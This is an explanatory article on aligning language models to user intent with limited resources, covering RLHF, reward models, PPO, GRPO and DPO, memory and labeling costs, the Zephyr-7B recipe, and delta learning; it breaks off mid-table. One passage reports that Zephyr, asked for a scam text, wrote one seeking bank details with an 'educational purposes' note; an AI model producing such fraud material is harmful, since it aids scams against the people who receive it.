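# Aligning language models to user intent with limited resources: methods and trade-offs

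## What aligning a model involves and where the cost lies

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a very large collection of text. This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a person asks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue it with questions about other capitals. After further training, the same model replies that the capital is Paris. Preference alignment means training or steering a model to give the answers its users prefer.

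According to Lambert, building a leading model often takes tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computation. A university group, or one person with a single GPU (the graphics processor used for most such training), has to leave out part of the process. What they can leave out depends on which parts cost the most. The natural place to start looking for those costs is a procedure that OpenAI published in 2022, because most later methods derive from it.

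### User intent and the three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3, an earlier pretrained model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted these models to act as the user intends. They took the user's intention to include both the explicit instruction and some expectations that users rarely state, such as that the answer should be truthful and not toxic, biased or otherwise harmful.

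Nobody can infer all of this from a prompt, so the researchers had about 40 contractors read prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, guess what the customer wanted, and judge answers accordingly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could differ from what the customers actually wanted. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In this literature, "user intent" therefore means the stated preferences of a small, mostly English-speaking group who worked from the researchers' instructions. Many cheaper methods replace the contractors with a language model, which moves the judgment one step further from the user.

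The training had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate good answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to give answers numerical scores that predicted these rankings. In the third stage, the language model generated answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the score. This use of a learned score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

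In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but a second test on prompts written for GPT-3 produced similar results.

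This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, because a modest model with good alignment training can please users more than a huge one without it. But alignment training does not make the small model more capable. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The reinforcement learning stage also lowered scores on several public language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into that stage.

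Recipes have since grown considerably. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million each of example answers and preference comparisons, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 problems whose answers a program can check. For several recent models, developers have gone further by training a set of specialist models and merging them into one. All of these recipes still use the elements described below.

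### Preference pairs and the reward model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt x with two answers, one marked chosen (y⁺) and one marked rejected (y⁻). Ranking several answers to the same prompt is a compact way to collect pairs, since four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

To turn pairs into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choice. It gives each item a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

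P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to pick either. If response A leads by one point, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

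The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimizes, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below, which leads to a stronger correction. The resulting reward model is only roughly accurate. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. Much higher accuracy would be hard to reach because people often disagree with each other.

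### The KL-limited objective, PPO and GRPO

A model that simply maximized such a score would sooner or later find answers that the reward model overrates. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training starts, usually after SFT. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, the trainer estimates it by comparing the probability of each sampled answer under π and π₀. A large penalty coefficient β keeps the model close to π₀, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to try to eliminate the alignment tax, the reward fell considerably and two of the affected test scores never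 fully recovered.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that InstructGPT used to pursue this objective. The model writes a batch of answers, and for each token PPO needs an advantage A, a number that tells how much better things went than expected. It then maximizes

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)],

where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipping limits the step. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from that batch once its probability has risen by more than 20%. The expensive part is the phrase "than expected". PPO gets its expectation from a value model (or critic), a second network, typically about as large as the language model, that has to learn alongside it.

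Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose eight answers to a math problem earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. If four are correct, their advantage is +1 and that of the others is −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and that of the others is −0.38, so a rare success gets more weight. Lambert reports a disagreement over dividing by the standard deviation. Some researchers drop this step because it inflates the weight of questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The counterargument is that a single success on a hard question may be the most useful signal in the batch. GRPO otherwise resembles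 PPO and uses the same clipping, but it puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to every question, so the work of generating answers can offset part of what GRPO saves in memory.

Small groups usually choose direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs with a classification loss and so needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training.

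### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the count that much later work uses. They assume full fine-tuning, in which every weight changes, with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision: most of the computation runs on 16-bit numbers, while the optimizer keeps its own records in 32 bits. Each parameter then needs

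- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it),
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight,
- 8 bytes for two running statistics that Adam keeps about past gradients.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter takes 128 GB of memory. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) also counts 16 bytes. *ChunkFT* (2026) counts 18 because it keeps gradients in 32 bits, which would give 144 GB.

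Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that the computer must keep until it has calculated the gradients. The memory they take depends on the number and length of the texts in a batch. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model of only 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB by the 16-byte rule and another 60 GB for activations, with 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Recomputing most activations when they are needed cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires roughly a third more computation.

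The rule appears to underestimate memory use. *FZOO* (2025) reproduces measurements for full fine-tuning with Adam, processing one text at a time without memory-saving techniques. A model with 6.7 billion parameters used 156 GB, compared with the 107 GB given by the rule. Across five model sizes from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, measured use was 27% to 52% higher than the rule's estimates. The 128 GB figure is therefore best treated as a minimum.

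Alignment methods then add further models. For simplicity, the table below assumes that every model has 8 billion parameters, frozen models take 2 bytes per parameter, all models stay in GPU memory throughout, and activations take no memory. Instead of fixing the model size, the last two columns give the largest model whose data structures for training would fit on a 24 GB consumer card or an 80 GB data-center card.

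| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total for 8 billion parameters | Largest model, 24 GB | Largest model, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | language model | none | 128 GB | 1.5 billion | 5.0 billion |
| DPO | language model | reference | 144 GB | 1.3 billion | 4.4 billion |
| GRPO | language model | reference, reward | 160 GB | 1.2 billion | 4.0 billion |
| PPO | language model, value model | reference, reward | 288 GB | 0.7 billion | 2.2 billion |

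None of the four fits on one 80 GB card. SFT would need at least two such cards and PPO at least four, with software that divides the load evenly. Running the model takes far less memory. In *GRZO* (2026), the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, take 16.0 GB, and total memory use peaks at 17.74 GB when the model runs on a batch of 16 texts. A 24 GB card can therefore run the model but falls more than 100 GB short of what full training needs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is meant to narrow this gap by freezing the original weights and training two small matrices per layer.

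Different assumptions can raise or lower these memory totals. A reward model can be much smaller than the model it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter language model. GRPO needs no reward model when a program can check the answers, which lowers its total to DPO's 144 GB. However, reinforcement learning has to generate text, and many systems load a second copy of the model into separate software to do this, which adds another 16 GB plus working space.

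In the table, GRPO uses 44% less memory than PPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, similarly puts the saving at close to half. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure for PPO, at more than three times the memory of SFT, compared with 2.25 times in the table. It estimates that PPO on Llama 7B would need 220 GB on each card of an eight-card machine, including 101 GB for activations, even with the optimizer state spread over all eight cards. This estimate is extrapolated from a smaller model because full PPO did not fit on the hardware used.

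The table is a fair guide to memory use for ordinary chat answers of about a thousand tokens, where the weights and their records take up most of the memory, but it can be far off for long answers. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical estimate for GRPO on a model of about 4 billion parameters with texts of 128,000 tokens, a length typical of agents working through many steps. Full fine-tuning would take 453 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), of which weights, gradients and optimizer records account for only 69 GiB. LoRA shrinks that part, but the total is still 403 GiB.

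### Five costs

A run can't start without enough memory. Four other requirements determine whether it is affordable and whether anyone can trust the outcome. A method that reduces one of the five may leave the others unchanged or even increase them.

The first step is collecting labels. OpenAI screened and trained its contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The 33,000 ranked prompts, with six or more pairs each, amount to some 200,000 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person each.

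People usually measure what alignment requires in computing time, which looks small beside that of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of their largest model, 60 for the reinforcement learning stage, and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. But a group that downloads a pretrained model skips the pretraining, so the comparison offers it little reassurance. A single card that sustained a tenth of a petaflop per second would need 600 days for the reinforcement learning stage. For a model of 8 billion parameters, it would need perhaps a twentieth of that, or about a month, and somewhat more once the reward and value models are included.

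Producing and scoring answers can take up most of the training time. When Santacroce and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA on Llama 7B, each sample took 17.2 seconds of inference and 1.5 seconds of weight updates. Methods that learn from a fixed collection of answers avoid most of that inference time.

Aligning a model also takes tuning runs, which are rarely reported. Learning rate, β and batch size all need setting, and a poor choice can make a good method look bad. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. Tülu 3 took thousands of experiments and evaluations to develop. For Olmo 3, another open model, testing four learning rates for SFT took 36 hours on 256 GPUs for each rate, or nearly 37,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one card running for one hour). Large laboratories have the hardware for this, but a small group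 that budgets only for the final run will probably end up with a model well short of what its method can do.

The fifth cost is evaluation. Asking people is slow and expensive, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades the answers. The main justification comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Five tests recur in work on cheap alignment, three with a judge and two without:

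- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and a GPT-4 judge grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has a judge compare answers to 805 mostly simple requests with those of a baseline model, and the result is a win rate.
- Arena-Hard works in the same way on 500 difficult prompts. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, and according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) its developers found that it tracked those votes better than other common automatic tests.
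- IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and measures how many the model obeys.
- GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems with one correct number each.

Judges tend to favor long answers, and alignment training tends to lengthen them, so a higher win rate may reflect length as much as quality. AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for length. Lambert is skeptical of chat scores in general and recalls a series of papers from 2023 and 2024 in which 7-billion-parameter models "beat" GPT-4 on such tests, but nobody went on to use the models. A better chat score also doesn't imply more knowledge. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised MT-Bench grades while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed.

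Test scores also vary by chance. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.88 on IFEval, against 0.25 on a mathematics test. Two evaluations of the same model would therefore typically differ by nearly two points on AlpacaEval. If a cheap method and an expensive one are each evaluated once, a gap of that size is no evidence that the expensive one is better.

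## Zephyr-7B: AI-labeled preferences without reinforcement learning

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, set out to make a small language model "aligned to user intent" without paying anyone to write or compare answers. They started with Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model that matched much larger ones on many tests, and kept the outline of InstructGPT's three stages. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the example answers, GPT-4 supplied the preferences, and DPO replaced both the reward model and PPO.

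The team measured success mainly with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which both use GPT-4 as the judge. So in this project, "user intent" means what GPT-4 rates highly, and the only human opinions it reflects are those that had already shaped GPT-4.

### Dialogues and AI feedback

For SFT, the team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of it often got capital letters wrong. It also opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, a problem in about 5% of the data, and filtered out unhelpful answers, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

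The preferences came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset built from 63,967 prompts in six existing collections. For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing about a million scores in total. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers described what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four answers at once, and had it give reasons. Using a model's judgments in place of people's is called AI feedback.

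To test how well GPT-4's judgments match human ones, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning questions, where it recorded more losses for the researchers' own model than people did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were closer to the students' verdicts.

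In a second test, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices correctly 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets with human labels. Training on human-labeled data as well raised this to 71.0%, but nearly all of the gain was on the three datasets the extra labels came from. On the fourth, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. GPT-4's labels seem to have been a reasonable general substitute for human ones, though they missed some of what particular groups of people prefer.

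The Zephyr team built each preference pair by marking the answer with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs too easy and too uniform. All the answers came from models other than Zephyr, the model being trained, so the data was off-policy.

### From the KL-limited objective to the DPO loss

PPO optimizes E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) by sampling answers and scoring them with a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to target the same optimum using only preference pairs.

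Their derivation begins with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. The reward term is an average over the same answers, so for a given prompt x the two can be combined:

maximize E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization:

minimize E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) − r(x, y) / β].

Next, define a distribution that reweights the reference model's answers according to their reward:

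π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The sum runs over every possible answer y. Dividing by Z(x), the normalizer, makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π\*, the problem becomes

minimize KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore π\*, known as the optimal policy. It favors answers with higher rewards, and β determines how strongly. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

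This does not yet give a practical method, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to find Z(x). But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is still unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when it compares two answers to one prompt, the normalizer cancels:

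P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β log(π\*(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π\*(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))).

What remains is to put the model in training, π, in place of π\* and adjust it until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimizing

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))).

This has the same form as the loss for a reward model, except that β times a log-ratio replaces the score r, so the language model acts as its own reward model. The equivalence with the original objective assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge well and that the network is flexible enough to represent π\*.

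Suppose partway through training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The model gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about 0.05 times. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

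The gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and both changes are weighted by σ(−margin). This weight is 0.50 at the start of training, 0.38 in the example and 0.62 if the example's log-ratios are swapped, so pairs the model ranks wrongly have more influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

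The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, which is a weakness. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, although the chosen answer has become about 150 times less probable. Lambert reports that training often lowers both probabilities, and lowers the rejected answer's more. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that no judge has compared, and the practical effect is not well understood.

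DPO needs only the probabilities of two fixed texts under two models. Lambert points out that a group can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory. For a model of 8 billion parameters, that frees 16 GB.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Later comparisons with reinforcement learning have been somewhat less favorable to DPO. According to Lambert, who was on the Zephyr team, DPO produced no influential model for months after its publication, and the breakthrough came from a lower learning rate. Zephyr's peak learning rate for DPO was 0.0000005, one-fortieth of its rate for SFT.

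### Cost and results

Tunstall and colleagues ran their experiments on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and a run typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. They updated all the weights and did not try LoRA, although they expected it to give similar results. At 18 bytes per parameter, DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 126 GB before activations, more than one of these GPUs can hold, so they used ZeRO to split the load across GPUs. A university group could rent this hardware for an afternoon.

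Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, a Meta model with ten times as many parameters that was trained with extensive human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model and Llama2-Chat-70B won 92.7%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4 was well ahead on both tests, with 8.99 and 95.3%.

The comparison with Llama is limited evidence for the training method because much of the result comes from the stronger base model. Mistral's own chat version of the same 7-billion-parameter model already scored 6.84 on MT-Bench. Comparing different ways of training the same base model shows DPO's contribution more clearly. In the runs below, each stage made one pass over its data.

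| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model never learned the format of a conversation, so it could answer correctly and then keep printing the markers that separate speakers' turns. Training it to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers made it worse, but training it on comparisons between answers improved its MT-Bench score, so the rejected answers evidently carried useful information. Tunstall and colleagues describe the improvement from DPO as large on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but the AlpacaEval gain was 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.2.

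The released model was trained on the preference data three times, which accounts for its higher scores. After the first pass it could rank nearly all of the training pairs correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but further passes still helped. The team compared several combinations of SFT and DPO passes on MT-Bench, so the 7.34 is the best of several results and probably a little high. GPT-4 also provided the preferences and judged the results, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favors models distilled from it.

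Zephyr's results were more modest on tests that did not use a judge. On MMLU, it scored 61.4 and Llama2-Chat-70B scored 69.8. Zephyr did better on TruthfulQA, 57.4 to 44.9, but UltraFeedback's prompts include that test's questions, so the comparison was hardly fair.

Mathematics and programming were Zephyr's weakest areas on MT-Bench. One example that the team chose to show improvement after DPO contains an arithmetic mistake. In the problem, a company invests $8,000 in the first year and half of the previous year's amount in each of the next two. The model correctly calculated yearly investments of $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000, but gave their total as $12,000 instead of $14,000. Cui and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on UltraFeedback with PPO, and suggested that the base model and a shortage of relevant data caused it.

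### Small open models since Zephyr

These results date from 2023. Developers have since trained small open models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, which Zephyr's recipe did not teach. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek made compact reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on worked solutions from its much larger R1. Alibaba trained the smaller models in its Qwen3 family by having a larger one grade their output token by token.

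Better post-training has also continued to improve results when the base model stays nearly the same. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on a set of popular tests rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged. Zephyr's recipe is still used as one stage of longer ones. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, include DPO on preferences from models, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners try this first.

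### Style, knowledge and the imitation criticism

A few months before Zephyr appeared, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on learning from a stronger model's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

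The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. When asked to compare two families of reinforcement learning algorithms, an imitation model wrote a tidy, confident overview that was almost entirely wrong. A judge who doesn't check facts can easily reward such an answer, which is a serious problem for any project that relies on chat scores.

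The criticism applies to Zephyr only in part. Gudibande and colleagues tested supervised imitation, which corresponds to Zephyr's SFT stage, and noted that using the stronger model for feedback might work better. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 mostly graded answers that other models had written. The ablation supports this distinction between imitation and feedback, since DPO raised the MT-Bench score and further imitation lowered it. Gudibande and colleagues also accept that imitation effectively replaces expensive labels when the base model is already strong, as Mistral 7B was.

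None of this shows that AI feedback adds knowledge. When Cui and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model with PPO, its average win rate in chat comparisons rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. For general chat training, the critics seem to be right that most knowledge has to come from pretraining.

Imitating ChatGPT can still improve narrow skills. Gudibande and colleagues raised the larger model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 20% to 27% by training it on just 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of that test. Lambert rejects the broader view that post-training only changes style, pointing out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can improve a base model's reasoning across many tests. A small group can get a polite assistant from a recipe like Zephyr's, but if it needs expertise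 in a subject, it should choose a base model that already has it or collect training data for that subject.

### Who pays for the labels, and who may use them

The few dozen GPU-hours per Zephyr training run don't include most of the work behind the model. Other people had already pretrained Mistral 7B, generated 1.47 million dialogues, and paid for GPT-4's scores. A public dataset has to be made only once, and UltraFeedback served a great many later projects. But a group whose users speak another language or work in a specialized field may need labels of its own. Lambert estimated in 2026 that a judgment costs under $0.01 from a leading model and $1 or more from a person. At those rates, one comparison for each of 64,000 prompts would cost less than $640 with a model and at least $64,000 with people.

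Tunstall and colleagues aimed to make Zephyr helpful and did not study whether it gave harmful answers. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included safety conversations in UltraFeedback. When the team asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one that promised an iPhone in return for bank details and added a note that the message was for educational purposes. A model trained to imitate another can acquire some of its safety behavior. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models became less toxic as they trained them on more of ChatGPT's answers. But a group that releases a model to the public can't rely on this effect, and ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing safety training.

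Zephyr's approach also raises a contractual problem because both of its teachers were OpenAI models. As of late 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that wants to sell a chatbot trained on GPT-4's judgments takes an obvious risk. The risk is less clear for a university group that publishes a research model, or for someone who downloads a dataset like UltraFeedback and has never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

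The simplest way around this is to use teachers with open weights, after checking their licenses, which can also carry conditions. The group can then also run the teacher on its own hardware, and the provider can't change or withdraw it halfway through a project. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams independently decided to use Qwen3 32B, an open model, to write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model from the same family, to write the rejected ones.

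## Delta learning: preference data made by two weak models

GPT-4 graded every answer in Zephyr's preference data, and some of the answers came from models far stronger than Zephyr. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead had one small model write all the chosen answers and an even smaller one write all the rejected answers, without checking which answer in each pair was better. On standard tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched one trained on a far more expensive dataset.

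### Rebuilding Tülu 3's preference data

Tülu 3 8B was trained on the expensive dataset. The model's developers had strong models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. The developers then used the scores to build preference pairs, much as the Zephyr team had.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and started from the same SFT model, but replaced all the answers. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. They built two more datasets the same way, pairing Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B with 1B. The table gives the SFT model's scores before and after DPO on each dataset, with Qwen 2.5 3B's scores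 for comparison.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 3B itself | Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | + Llama 3B over 1B | + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | + Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
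| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 15.8 | 24.9 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
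| HumanEval+ (programming) | 87.4 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The model trained on the best cheap dataset averaged 0.4 points higher than the one trained on Tülu 3's dataset. Nearly all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval, and both models average 66.1 on the other ten tests. Even a tie is remarkable given how much less the first dataset cost.

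Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. On MATH it scores twice as high as the student, so the student's gains there may come partly from learning from a better model. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are a cleaner test. Qwen 1.5B scores 66.2 on GSM8K, almost ten points below the student, yet training on its answers raised the student's score from 76.0 to 79.8. The student's average across all benchmarks rose by 2.1 points, although Qwen 1.5B's average is 11.4 points lower than the student's.

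Geng and colleagues also checked the assumption that the larger model's response is better. GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on those labels gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo 2 7B, which reached 55.0 with it and 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

These savings apply only to the data. DPO on 100,000 pairs took four to six hours on one H100 machine, or 32 to 48 GPU-hours if the machine had the usual eight GPUs. The team tried four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes, then repeated the best setup with five random seeds and reported the best run. Tülu 3's developers had also picked the best of several seeds.

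### The hypothesis and its controlled tests

Let μ(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, by whatever standard the trainer cares about. Geng and colleagues call the difference μ(x, y⁺) − μ(x, y⁻) the delta. Their hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs with a positive delta for which two things are true of a model M:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what M can already write, so SFT on it hurts M or at best does nothing.
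2. Preference training on the pair nevertheless raises M's quality above μ(x, y⁺).

In the simplest test, quality was defined as the number of bold sections in an answer. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers then trained it on 16,384 examples with fixed numbers of bold sections.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
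| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over another 3 | 6.1 |

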